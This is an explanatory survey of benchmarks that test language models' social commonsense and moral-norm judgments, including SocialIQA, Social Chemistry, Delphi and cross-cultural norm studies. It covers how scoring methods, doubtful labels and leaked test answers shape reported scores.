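| T5 | 2.78 | 2.77 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

T5 wrote the most relevant rules, scoring 2.78 out of 3 for relevance when it chose its own labels. GPT-2 XL followed given labels more consistently and had the best score on five of the nine attributes raters checked. No model did well on all nine, and the actions GPT-2 XL wrote matched the required social judgment only about half the time.

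In the third row of the table, GPT-2 XL started from random settings instead of its usual training on ordinary text, and its rules were barely more relevant than random ones. The model learned the right format from the Social Chemistry data, but most of the information about people that it needed seems to have come from the earlier training.

Some of the higher label scores mean little. When given the labels, GPT-2 XL scored 0.74 on legality, but human-written actions picked at random from other situations scored the same. Presumably most actions in the dataset are legal, so almost any text will match that label.

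Disagreement between people about the labels may also explain part of some of the models' low scores. In the first setting, the randomly picked human-written actions came with the labels that a worker had given them, so the actions and labels should have matched well. They scored only 0.57 on social judgment and 0.53 on cultural pressure, which suggests that the raters often disagreed with the original workers about how to label the same action. If so, even a perfect model would have had trouble scoring much above 0.57 on judgment.

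As a demonstration, Forbes and colleagues had GPT-2 XL write rules and labels for 50,000 political news headlines. The model wrote somewhat more rules about care and fairness for headlines from left-leaning outlets, and somewhat more about loyalty and sanctity for those from right-leaning outlets. Psychologists had found the same pattern in people. But the correlations were all below 0.07 in size, so the labels for a single headline are almost no help in telling which way its outlet leans.

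### Turning the rules into a short-judgment test

Most later tests use only a small part of this scheme. Researchers show the model the action from a rule and ask it to supply the judgment. For example, the correct answer for "speaking up when someone's doing something harmful to someone else" is that it's good.

Delphi, a model for answering moral questions about everyday situations, was an early large-scale use of the data in this form. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes how its developers combined Social Chemistry with other datasets into 1.7 million judgments without changing the workers' verdicts. According to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), Delphi took a short passage as input and, for most kinds of question, gave one of three labels: good, neutral or bad.

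A single verdict like this doesn't show what kind of judgment it is. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critique of Delphi, points out that the model's answers included "bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is medical advice, and an instruction to Mormons not to drink coffee, which is a religious rule. Social Chemistry's category label could have separated advice from morality, at least for the part of Delphi's data that came from Social Chemistry.

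The conversion also removes the situation and the other rules. The punching story would become four unrelated items about injuring a person, stealing, betraying a friend and wanting revenge. A model could get all four right without working out who did what to whom or considering whether being robbed by a friend excuses a punch.

Moral Stories (2021), a dataset that also draws on Social Chemistry's rules, keeps more of the context. Each item has a rule, a short story, and two actions, one that follows the rule and one that breaks it. In an example that *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* reprints, a father wants to make his yard more secure. He can install cameras or an electric fence, which shocks one of his children. But the item also includes the rule that it's responsible to keep children safe, so a model given that rule doesn't need to have learned the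 norm beforehand.

Researchers also differ in how they score the short judgments. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *TrustGPT*, reduced the dataset's many wordings to "it's good", "it's okay" and "it's wrong", and had the model answer with a single letter. Their "hard accuracy" counts only exact matches. Their "soft accuracy" also counts "it's okay" as correct for actions that the workers called good or wrong, because reasonable people may disagree about actions such as being mad at one's family for being inappropriate.

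The rule is too lenient, though the reason for it is sensible. A model that answered "it's okay" every time would get a perfect soft score, even if the list included theft and assault. Huang and colleagues reported soft accuracy above 90 percent for ChatGPT, which is hard to interpret without the hard accuracy. The expected-agreement label would have been a better way to allow for disagreement, since it could limit the leniency to actions that people dispute.

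Two more recent evaluations use the data in other ways. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) includes a prompt for turning an action and its judgment into a short scenario, with "Good", "Neutral" and "Bad" as the possible answers. The model is again given a story, but not the one that inspired the rule. The story may also reveal the answer, because whoever follows the prompt knows it while writing.

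*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* keeps all five steps of the original scale and has models rate 400 situations. One of its examples shows how this format can produce wrong labels. The situation is "saying no to being a bridesmaid at a friend's wedding", and the rule is that people should take part in the big events of their friends' lives when asked. The accepted answer, "expected/OK", is the label for taking part, so a model that rates the refusal "bad", which is consistent with the rule, is marked wrong.

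On these 400 items, GPT-5 matched the label 51.9 percent of the time, where guessing would give 20 percent. That isn't far below the 0.57 that human-written actions scored against their own labels in 2020, though the two figures come from different tasks and can be compared only roughly. Many of GPT-5's apparent mistakes may come from mismatched or doubtful labels rather than a failure to understand the norm.

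## Which situations, and whose norms, do these datasets cover?

Researchers can make a static benchmark very large because each item takes little work. A SocialIQA context averages 14 tokens in the training set, and a Social Chemistry situation is a single sentence. A crowdworker can write either one alone. To make an interactive version of the SocialIQA item in which Alex spills dinner, someone would have to decide who else is in the kitchen and what each person wants, then run a conversation and score it. Interactive tests therefore have far fewer scenarios, and SOTOPIA reused some situations from these datasets as starting points for its own.

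### The sources

All of SocialIQA's situations derive from ATOMIC's 24,000 events. Sap and colleagues sorted the questions into six types based on ATOMIC's nine kinds of inference.

| Type of question | Example | Share of items |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | What will Kai want to do next? | 29% |
| Reactions | How would Robin feel afterwards? | 21% |
| Descriptions | How would you describe Alex? | 15% |
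| Motivations | Why did Sydney do this? | 12% |
| Needs and effects | What does Remy need to do before this? What will happen to Sasha? | 23% together |

Forbes and colleagues took Social Chemistry's 104,000 situations from four places.

| Source | Situations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| r/confessions, a Reddit forum for personal admissions | 32,000 | "I'm scared of being a dad" |
| r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly | 30,000 | "banning my ex from my Spotify account" |
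| ROCStories, a collection of short stories by crowdworkers | 30,000 | "Clark Ryder was proud of his job as a photojournalist." |
| Dear Abby, an American advice column | 12,000 | "Family of Six Tries Not to Be a Burden on Weekend Hosts" |

Posts from the two Reddit forums mostly describe problems, since people rarely ask strangers to judge something that went well. ROCStories adds calmer scenes, such as a woman putting on slippers to protect her feet from toys. Forbes and colleagues chose ROCStories sentences that were likely to mention two people.

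### What the counts hide

The contexts in SocialIQA's training set use 15,764 different tokens, but the questions use only 1,165, as expected of questions built from templates. The questions also stay close to the event, covering what led up to it, what comes next, how someone feels and what kind of person would do it. None of the six question types covers what someone should say to the people affected.

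Social Chemistry has more variety, but most of it is about private life. Forbes and colleagues print five randomly chosen situations from each of its four sources. All ten from the two Reddit sources are about friends, partners, family or housework, and only four of the full twenty mention a job, a school or the army. Twenty is a small sample, and the dataset includes rules about bosses and coworkers, but a model trained on it would get far more examples of couples quarrelling than of people dealing with a landlord or a court.

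Status is mostly missing too. The characters in the items that Sap and colleagues print have little more than first names, and only Skylar the concierge is introduced by occupation. Forbes and colleagues acknowledge that identity can change which norm applies. They note that wanting to call the police on a neighbour, one of their situations, might be worse if the neighbour is African American, because of racial profiling. A one-line situation seldom includes such facts and has little room for history. Whether it is petty to ban an ex from a Spotify account may depend on who pays for it and how the couple parted, and the title includes neither.

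The full Reddit posts often explain these things, but Forbes and colleagues used only the titles. The r/AmITheAsshole titles came from the Scruples researchers, who had already removed the opening "AITA for" and put the rest in the present tense. Forbes and colleagues also left out Reddit users' votes on who was in the wrong. The crowdworkers therefore wrote rules about a single line in the poster's own words, while Reddit users could read the whole account.

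Lee and Goldwasser collected from the forum 14,391 verdicts by 30 very active users, covering 9,663 of the situations. In 68 percent of the verdicts, the user judged the poster's conduct acceptable. Restoring the missing context would improve many situations, but people would still disagree about some of them. For example, two users who had the full account disagreed about whether it was acceptable for a poster to refuse to give up a pet for the sake of a partner's daughter's health.

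The dataset probably also has fewer of the darkest situations than the original forums. Forbes and colleagues used keywords to filter out the worst posts from r/confessions, and workers could skip anything sexual or disturbing, such as posts about suicide or abuse.

### The people behind the rules

Forbes and colleagues limit their study to "English-speaking cultures represented within North America". They give greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as an example of conduct that people judge very differently elsewhere. They suggest that punching someone may be about equally unacceptable in many places.

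The 137 crowdworkers who wrote the rules, an average of about 2,100 each, were a much narrower group than North Americans as a whole. Eighty-nine percent identified as white and 7 percent as Black, and 94 percent had spent at least ten years in the United States. They were fairly evenly split between men and women, and between the middle class and the working class. About two-thirds were between 21 and 39. Sixty-three percent had no children, which is relevant to the rules about raising children.

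Having only 137 workers made it easier for Forbes and colleagues to train them with a paid quiz and check their early rules by hand. But the 292,000 rules they wrote are not all independent opinions, so the dataset is less like a survey of the public than its size suggests.

### How the datasets treat disagreement

SocialIQA accepts "mop up" by majority vote, whether three of five workers choose it or all five do. If the vote splits two, two and one, Sap and colleagues discard the item. The format therefore hides moderate disagreement and removes the items with the most disagreement. Some disagreement still remains, as new workers who took a sample of 900 test items chose the accepted answer 84 percent of the time.

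Sap and colleagues note that age and culture can influence theory of mind, so someone who gives a minority answer to a question about feelings may have understood the story but expected a different reaction.

Social Chemistry keeps unusual opinions and records expected agreement with them, but each estimate is a guess by one member of the same small group. Forbes and colleagues had 50 workers label each of 400 rules to see how much the guesses depend on who makes them. They used a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant.

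Women expected more people to agree with a given judgment than men did. So did workers who lived in cities, had more education, came from larger households or lived in states that tend to vote Democratic. These effects were small; the largest coefficient was 0.104, for women's estimates of agreement about actions. For the judgments themselves, the results table shows a significant effect only for education, although the text also mentions women and younger workers.

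Background may still matter, because the experiment compared people who had nearly all lived in the United States for a decade or more, and the results don't include race. The experiment can't show how someone in Lagos or Seoul would have labelled the same rules. Even within the United States, individual verdicts can be hard to predict. Lee and Goldwasser built a model to predict each Reddit user's verdicts from that user's earlier comments. It reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that gives both verdicts equal weight) of 61 out of 100, compared with 49 for random guessing. They partly blame a shortage of data, as they had fewer than 500 verdicts per user on average.

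### The dispute over Delphi

Whose norms these are became a public question in October 2021, when the Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online. Anyone could type in a situation and get a moral judgment. Delphi rated "killing a bear" as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Visitors had entered more than four million queries by the time Delphi's developers revised *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, their paper on the system.

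Delphi could also be badly wrong. It rated practising the drums as okay at 12:15pm and rude at 12:30pm, and accepted genocide "if it creates jobs". According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, people soon circulated racist and sexist answers on social media. The website added a disclaimer within days and later required visitors to tick three boxes before asking anything.

Delphi's knowledge of other countries was patchy. It called greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek normal in France and rude in Vietnam, which its developers considered correct, but it also called the greeting okay in Qatar. It rated eating with the left hand in India as normal, although people there consider it unclean.

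Social Chemistry accounts for 1.5 million of the 1.7 million judgments in the Commonsense Norm Bank, Delphi's training data. That is about five judgments for every Social Chemistry rule, so there are far fewer separate opinions than judgments.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object to the whole project as well as to Delphi's mistakes. They argue that a judgment is a claim about how people ought to act, so a program that labels new situations "wrong" prescribes conduct even if its developers only meant to describe what people think. If the aim is to describe opinion, they say, researchers should compare the method with surveys and other established ways of studying it. They also point out that the workers behind the source datasets were overwhelmingly white and American, where the datasets report this.

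Talat and colleagues' other main objection is to averaging people's moral judgments. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, the first version of the critique, they describe a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox, and the average guess came very close to the truth. This worked because anyone could check the ox's weight. Moral questions have no such check, and a majority can be prejudiced, as majorities in parts of Europe are against Roma. Societies change such views through argument, and they fear that a machine's verdict would leave people with nobody to argue with or hold responsible.

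In the revised *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Delphi's developers reply that one can report common moral beliefs without endorsing them. They compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has collected people's moral views in many countries since 1981 without prescribing any. They also reject the argument that conflicting judgments can't lead to consistent principles. Moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and revise them until they fit together, a method John Rawls called reflective equilibrium.

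The second reply is sound as a point about philosophy, though the developers concede that Delphi doesn't resolve conflicts the way these theories require. The comparison with the survey is weaker. The World Values Survey publishes its results by country or region, so readers know whose opinions they are reading. Delphi's answer was "it's wrong", with no population or percentage. A reader would naturally take that as a verdict, whatever the disclaimer said. An answer such as "most of our American workers thought this was wrong" would have been much closer to a survey result.

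A bias test by Delphi's developers shows how easily descriptions of the world get mixed up with moral judgments. They combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups to make about 8,000 sentences, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3 percent of them, most often for groups such as the poor and the homeless. When the sentences said that people *should* have the right, it disagreed with only 0.2 percent. Some of the first answers may therefore have described how the world treats poor people rather than what they deserve, but a user couldn't have told which ones.

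In the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) are more careful about this. They describe Delphi as a system that predicts the moral judgments of US participants, and say that mainly educated, white crowdworkers produced the Norm Bank. They release the data without necessarily endorsing its judgments. They therefore concede much of what Talat and colleagues had said about whose views the model contains. However, they still argue for teaching AI systems with "moral textbooks", which sounds more like instruction than description.

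In the reported tests, Delphi matched the workers' labels on 92.8 percent of unseen items from the Norm Bank, while GPT-4 matched 79.5 percent without any examples. Delphi had trained on the same workers' habits of wording and labelling, and GPT-4 hadn't, so the gap doesn't establish that Delphi had better moral sense. The older GPT-3's score rose from 60.2 to 82.8 percent once its instructions included some examples, so showing a model the expected kind of answer clearly makes a large difference.

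### Norms from other countries

More recent datasets include people elsewhere. The Global Study of Everyday Norms, the largest comparison, had more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rate 150 scenarios. Each scenario pairs one of 15 ordinary behaviours, such as talking, flirting or reading a newspaper, with one of 10 situations. Social Chemistry has roughly 700 times as many situations as this study has scenarios, but the study has about 180 times as many participants as Social Chemistry had workers. Everyone in the study rated the same kinds of conduct, so researchers can compare the answers directly.

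In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used the study to test GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, asking each model to predict the average rating in a named society. The models' estimates varied far too little across societies, with a spread only 43 to 49 percent of that in the survey.

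The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. The correlation between their estimates and the survey averaged between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The models did best on kissing and flirting, and badly on talking and reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar.

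Writing the instructions in the local language helped only a little. Whether prompted in English or Arabic, none of the models reproduced the difference the survey found between Algeria and Saudi Arabia.

In a version of the test that named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. These ratings weren't especially close to Americans' survey answers, so the models seem to default to their own estimates of American norms rather than to the views Americans reported. Tests made from Social Chemistry don't usually name a country either. A model could do well on them by relying on this default, so a good score wouldn't be evidence that it could adjust to a user from somewhere else.

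Most of the survey's participants were university students, though one of the models was hardly more accurate when asked to predict students' ratings specifically. National averages also hide disagreement within each country, much as majority labels do. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) argues that language researchers' culture benchmarks often define culture inconsistently and too simply.

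Other datasets cover fewer cultures in more depth. *NormGenesis* (2025) has 360 norms, ten in each of 12 categories for each of English, Korean and Chinese. It uses them to generate conversations and labels whether the speaker in each turn follows a norm, breaks it or repairs an earlier breach. Unlike an isolated rule of thumb, these labels capture how an apology can change the way people see an earlier offence.

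*Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (2026) instead uses dilemmas closely tied to life in Denmark. The model gives advice in its own words, and the researchers compare it with solutions that reflect human views. Smaller models agreed with these solutions more often than larger ones, and Mistral Small 3.2 did particularly well. The small models probably didn't know more about Denmark. The researchers found that Mistral Small tended to give short, general advice, as people did, while larger models added specific suggestions that the human solutions lacked, even when the basic intention was similar. The score therefore partly measures how closely a model's advice matches the style of the human solutions.

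## What do models score, and what does a score depend on?

SocialIQA scores have risen from about 65 percent in 2019 to a little over 80 percent, which is close to what people score. But the same model's score can differ by 20 points depending on how researchers get an answer from it.

### Two ways to score an item

In likelihood scoring, the model never sees the options side by side. Researchers give it the situation and the question, and calculate how probable the model makes each answer as the next piece of text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If q is the situation with its question and a is an answer, the model's choice is the answer with the highest

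P(a | q)

Each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so long answers tend to lose to short ones. Researchers often correct for this by taking the logarithm and dividing it by the answer's length:

score(a) = ln P(a | q) ÷ number of characters in a

Some divide by the number of tokens instead. Others compare P(a | q) with the probability of the same answer without the question, so that an answer isn't chosen just because its wording is common. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, tried these corrections on 15 models. Dividing by the number of characters gave the best SocialIQA score for 13 of them.

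In letter scoring, researchers give the model all the options, labelled A, B and C, and it answers with a letter, as people do on multiple-choice tests.

The two methods disagree on this invented example. Robin borrowed a neighbour's ladder and broke it. What will Robin want to do next?

| Option | Probability of the text | Logarithm | Logarithm per character | Probability of the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
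| A. go home | 2% | −3.9 | −0.56 | 15% |
| B. offer to pay for a new ladder | 0.05% | −7.6 | −0.26 | 80% |
| C. climb onto the roof | 0.02% | −8.5 | −0.45 | 5% |

Likelihood scoring without a length correction picks "go home", a short, common phrase that could follow almost any story. Letter scoring picks the offer to pay. Dividing by length also picks the offer here, but in another item it could favour a wrong answer that is long and predictably worded.

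Letter scoring can underestimate what a model knows if the model hasn't yet learned how multiple-choice questions work. Gu and colleagues tested one model at several points in its training on MMLU, a benchmark of school and professional subjects. Under letter scoring, the model stayed at chance until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, although it had scored above chance much earlier under likelihood scoring.

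### How far the method moves a score

In a 2023 addition to their 2022 paper, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues used both methods to test models on 400 SocialIQA items, without giving them any solved examples. An early version of GPT-3.5 scored 53 percent by likelihood but did no better than guessing with letters. A later version, which OpenAI had also trained on people's ratings of its answers, scored 55 percent by likelihood and 60 percent with letters. The researchers could test GPT-4 only with letters, because OpenAI no longer let outsiders see the probabilities needed to score by likelihood.

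Published scores for Meta's Llama 2 models differ just as much. LLM Reference's *SocialIQA*, a web page that tracks published results, lists Meta's reported score of 50.9 percent for the version with 34 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Gu and colleagues measured 65.9 percent for the version with 13 billion. Meta gave its model no solved examples, while Gu and colleagues gave theirs five and used letters, so the two scores don't show that the smaller model understands people better.

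Letters don't always help. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, compared the methods on 22 models and eight benchmarks, not including SocialIQA. Letters raised average accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 40 to 69 percent, but lowered it from 71 to 34 percent on HellaSwag, where the model has to continue a text. SocialIQA, like CommonsenseQA, has ordinary questions with short answers, and Gu and colleagues found that the stronger models did better on it with letters.

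The OLMES standard therefore has researchers score each model both ways and report the better result. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a family of openly published models, follows this rule. The rule is fair to weak models that can't yet answer with a letter, but taking the higher of two imperfect measurements slightly inflates every model's score. It also makes versions harder to compare. The original OLMo-7B scored 56.5 percent on SocialIQA by likelihood, and its successor scored 76.1 percent with letters. The gain may come partly from better social knowledge and partly from learning to answer with a letter.

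A testing tool can also change the task by accident. In EvalScope's *SIQA*, the documentation for a current tool, the sample item includes a question about what Tracy needs to do "before this" and three options, but not the situation. Other items seem to omit it too, since the tool's prompts average 289 characters and the standard instructions take up about 185. The remaining 100 or so are barely enough for a question and three answers. A model tested this way would have to guess what "this" was, much as BERT-large did when Sap and colleagues deliberately withheld the situation.

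### The record since 2019

| Year | Model | Accuracy | How researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | BERT-large | 64.5% | Fine-tuned, test set |
| 2021 | Model by Lourie and other researchers | about 83% | Fine-tuned, test set |
| 2022 | GPT-3 | 55% | Up to 35 solved examples, likelihood, dev set |
| 2022 | PaLM | 73% | Up to 5 solved examples, dev set |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 79% | No examples, letters, 400 dev items |
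| 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 78.9% | 5 solved examples, letters, 1,000 dev items |
| 2026 | Hy4 flash Base | 80.1% | No examples |

GPT-3 was not fine-tuned on SocialIQA, so the drop from 83 percent in 2021 to 55 percent in 2022 doesn't mean that models got worse. Fine-tuning also gave BERT-large a separate component that learned to score each combination of situation, question and answer. Among models without fine-tuning on SocialIQA, scores rose from 55 percent to about 80 in about a year and have risen little since.

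The 2026 figure comes from Tencent's model card, the document a developer publishes with a model, as quoted by LLM Reference. Hy4 flash Base scored 80.1 percent, and the best of the models Tencent compared it with scored 82.7 percent. Ten current models averaged about 80 percent in Balepur and colleagues' audit, so Hy4 flash Base's score is not unusual.

Leading laboratories seem to have mostly stopped reporting SocialIQA scores for their main models. LLM Reference tracks 11 models, none from OpenAI or Anthropic. The only Google DeepMind models it includes are Gopher and Chinchilla, from 2021 and 2022. LLM Stats, another tracker, lists nine models, mostly from Microsoft and Google, with a top score of 78 percent. Laboratories may have published scores that neither tracker lists. SocialIQA is now used mainly to check small models and base models, which are trained to predict text but not further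 trained as assistants. Hy4 flash Base is one such base model, and OLMES includes SocialIQA among its ten tasks for the same purpose.

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) describes how benchmarks often go out of use. Scores climb until they level off, often at 90 to 95 percent, and researchers then blame the remaining errors on bad labels and move on to something harder. SocialIQA is unusual because its scores levelled off near 80 percent. Llama 3 70B answered 93.7 percent of a set of difficult school science questions correctly, but only 78.9 percent of SocialIQA's items. Either everyday social life is harder for these models than science, or many of the items are flawed.

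### Questions about the other person

In 2022, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues looked at which items GPT-3 got wrong. They tested three sizes of the model on the development set, giving each 0 to 35 solved examples of the same type of question. The largest model did only slightly better than the others, and increasing the examples from 10 to 35 added only one point.

GPT-3 did 5 to 15 points better on questions about the main actor in a situation than on questions about anyone else. In the babysitting item, for instance, it confused Tracy with Aubrey. BERT-large made the same kind of mistake in 2019. Asked how Alex would feel after beating Aubrey at arm wrestling, it chose a feeling that fitted the loser.

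Sap, Le Bras and colleagues suggest that models do worse on questions about secondary characters because of the text they were trained on. Most stories describe the thoughts and feelings of one person at a time, so a model trained on them would see many more examples about main characters. Sap and colleagues also mention that the model may misidentify whom a pronoun refers to. Questions about secondary characters could also be more ambiguous, in which case people would do worse on them too.

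GPT-4 still showed a 7-point gap between questions about the main actor and questions about other people, but this is weak evidence. If the 400 items were typical of the dev set, only about 110 were about someone other than the main actor, and a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The original finding is more reliable because it is based on about 540 such questions.

This kind of mistake would matter in conversation, where the model often needs to predict the reaction of someone other than the person acting.

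### What it means to match people

Sap and colleagues had three new workers answer 900 dev items and 900 test items. Their accuracy was 86.9 percent on the dev items and 84.4 percent on the test items. Other samples of 900 would have given slightly different results, and the standard error estimates by how much:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the accuracy and n is the number of items. For the test set, the standard error is √(0.844 × 0.156 ÷ 900), or about 1.2 percentage points. Two standard errors on either side of the accuracy give a range of roughly 82 to 87 percent for the test set and 85 to 89 percent for the dev set. These ranges reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of items. Three other workers might have scored higher or lower, and this calculation can't estimate by how much.

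The 83 percent from 2021 was therefore already within the human range on the test set. But most later scores are from the dev set, where people did better, so comparing them with the human 84 percent on the test set makes the models look closer to people than they are.

A model that scored 90 percent would be better than those workers at choosing the accepted answer, which is whatever most of the earlier workers chose. This is a narrower skill than understanding people. If 80 percent of people agreed on one answer to each item and 20 percent preferred another, with different people dissenting each time, the average person would score 80 percent. A model that always predicted the popular answer would score 100 percent, even if it were no better than anyone else at predicting how a particular person would feel. Knowing what most people expect is useful in conversation, but the other person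 may feel differently from most people.

### Doubtful labels and leaked answers

*Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2024) checked whether the accepted answers are the most plausible ones. Five people rated each option for 125 items from SocialIQA's dev set, on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Nobody rated more than one option for the same question, so the options couldn't influence one another.

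For 22.4 percent of the items, the accepted answer wasn't the one with the highest average rating. In one, Ash redeems themselves by retaking a test they had failed, and the question is how Ash will feel. "Proud" got 4.8, "relieved" 4.2 and "accomplished" 3.6, but "proud" isn't the accepted answer. All three options fit, as in the item about Quinn crying.

The 22 percent figure may overstate the share of wrong labels. It relies on averages of only five ratings, which are unreliable, and when Palta and colleagues showed new people the complete items, the majority chose the accepted answer more than 87 percent of the time. But when the researchers read through the doubtful items, they found that most were ambiguous or had options that didn't fit the question. These problems were much rarer in a comparison group.

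| Who answered | Doubtful items | Other items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.2% | 94.4% | 89.1% |
| GPT-4 | 53.8% | 89.9% | 81.7% |
| Yi 34B | 61.5% | 94.4% | 87.0% |
| Average of nine models | 53.8% | 84.1% | 77.3% |

Yi 34B, an openly available model, did as well as people on the clearer items. GPT-4 was 4.5 points behind people on these and 17 points behind on the doubtful ones, which account for much of its overall gap. The comparison included only about 26 doubtful items, so the exact figures are unreliable. A model that got every clear item right and half of the doubtful ones would score roughly 89 percent. Even perfect social knowledge probably wouldn't get a model to 100 percent, so scores in the low 80s may have less room to rise than they seem to.

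Some of the remaining mistakes may still be real. Vendrow and colleagues cleaned up parts of 15 older benchmarks, though not SocialIQA, by giving the questions to several strong models and checking by hand every question that any model got wrong. In most of the benchmarks, bad labels and badly written questions accounted for more than half of the apparent mistakes, but some mistakes were real. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which turns out to be a bad idea because "it got full of ink". Most of the models answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee.

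Training on a test's answers raises scores. SocialIQA's dev set is public, including the answers, and is part of BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's training text included some BIG-Bench data. Sap, Le Bras and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's score of 79 percent couldn't be taken as evidence of near-human ability. Balepur and colleagues found that across their 12 benchmarks, models generally did better on items with copies online, as one would expect if they had memorized some of them. Bad labels lower scores and leaked answers raise them, so both effects could be large and partly cancel out in a score of 80 percent.

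Wrong labels can help reveal that a model has seen a benchmark's answers. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for questions on which stronger models disagreed with the accepted answer more often than weaker ones, a sign that the accepted answer is wrong. They used 114 models and seven benchmarks, again not including SocialIQA. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95 percent were mislabelled, according to the combined judgments of several strong models. One model matched the wrong labels 78 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for similar models. Land and Bikel think it had either seen the answers or been tuned too closely to the benchmark. Researchers could run the same check on SocialIQA, where a model that reliably picked the accepted answer for items like Ash's would deserve suspicion.

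### Predicting what people find appropriate

Researchers can score short judgments of conduct without a single correct answer by asking the model to predict people's average rating. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. It used ratings from 555 Americans (coincidentally the same number), each of whom had rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

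They asked each model five times to estimate the average American rating of a scenario, and averaged its answers. They then measured how far the model was from the real average, and how far each person's own ratings were from it:

mean absolute error = average of |estimate − people's average rating|

| Model | Mean absolute error | People with a larger error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
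| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

Only the models could answer with decimals, but this made little difference. GPT-4.5 still beat 553 of the 555 people when its estimates were rounded to whole numbers. Comparing each person with the model on the same 50 scenarios also gave almost the same result.

The bigger problem is that the models had to predict the group's average rating, while the people gave their own. If half of a group rates chewing gum in class 2 and the other half rates it 6, the average is 4. Everyone in the group is then off by 2, and a model that answers 4 is exactly right. Strimling and colleagues reply that when people rate how appropriate something is, they are largely reporting what they think the shared norm is. That is partly true, but people also disagree about norms and know that they do. A fairer test would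 ask people to predict the average too, which Strimling and colleagues suggest for future work. Until someone runs that test, the result is good evidence that models know American norms well, but much weaker evidence that they know them better than Americans do.

The models also tended to be wrong about the same things. GPT-4.5 gave reading in church 2.7, while people gave it 6.4. Two of the three newer models also rated it clearly too low, although GPT-5 rated it too high. Strimling and colleagues suspect that people were rating the reading of hymns and scripture, while the models were rating someone reading a novel. All four models rated kissing at the cinema as more acceptable than people did, perhaps because films and books often show it. Because the errors overlap, averaging several models' answers would help less than if their errors were independent.

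Accuracy falls when the questions go beyond the United States. GPT-5's error of 0.81 is about 9 percent of the scale's length. In the 90-society study by Eriksson and colleagues, GPT-5's average error was 0.87 on a scale five points long, or about 17 percent. The comparison is rough because the scenarios were different. All four models in that study also rated everyday behaviour as less acceptable, on average, than the people surveyed did.

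An accurate average doesn't show how much people disagree, or what they do when someone breaks a norm. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) examined models' predictions of how people react to such breaches. Every model's answers varied less than people's. The models also predicted that observers would step in more often than people said they would, and recommended more confrontational responses. For example, a model could correctly predict how rude most people find talking during a film, but wrongly predict that the person in the next seat would complain.

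## What does a fixed question leave out of a conversation?

A static score is an average over questions that researchers have already written, while a score for conversation is an average over conversations that the model helps to create. Gong and colleagues put this difference into symbols. In a static benchmark, the model receives a story S, a question Q and a set of options O, and chooses the option it finds most probable:

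o* = the option o in O with the highest P(o | S, Q)

Its accuracy over N items is

accuracy = (1 ÷ N) × Σ [o* is the accepted answer]

The bracket is 1 when the choice matches the accepted answer and 0 otherwise. In the item about Tracy and Austin, S is the awkward moment in the elevator, Q is the question of why Tracy did this, and O contains the three possible motives.

For conversation, Gong and colleagues use an expected score. In a simplified form that leaves out the model's estimate of the other person's state of mind, it is

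M(π, T) = E [ Σ w(t) × g(D up to turn t, T) ], with D drawn from P(D | π, H, T)

- T is the task, such as comforting someone or helping them write a document.
- π is the model's policy, meaning how likely it is to give each possible reply at each point in a conversation.
- H is the human partner.
- D is one complete conversation, and P(D | π, H, T) is the probability that this model and this person would have it.
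- g is a score for the conversation up to turn t. It can combine several qualities, such as empathy and clarity.
- w(t) is the weight of each turn. The weights add up to one, and if the last turn has all the weight, only the ending counts.
- E is the average over all the conversations that could happen, with likely ones counting for more.

How a model responds affects the course of a conversation, and therefore the material on which the model is scored. The other person also affects the conversation, so the same model can score differently with different people.

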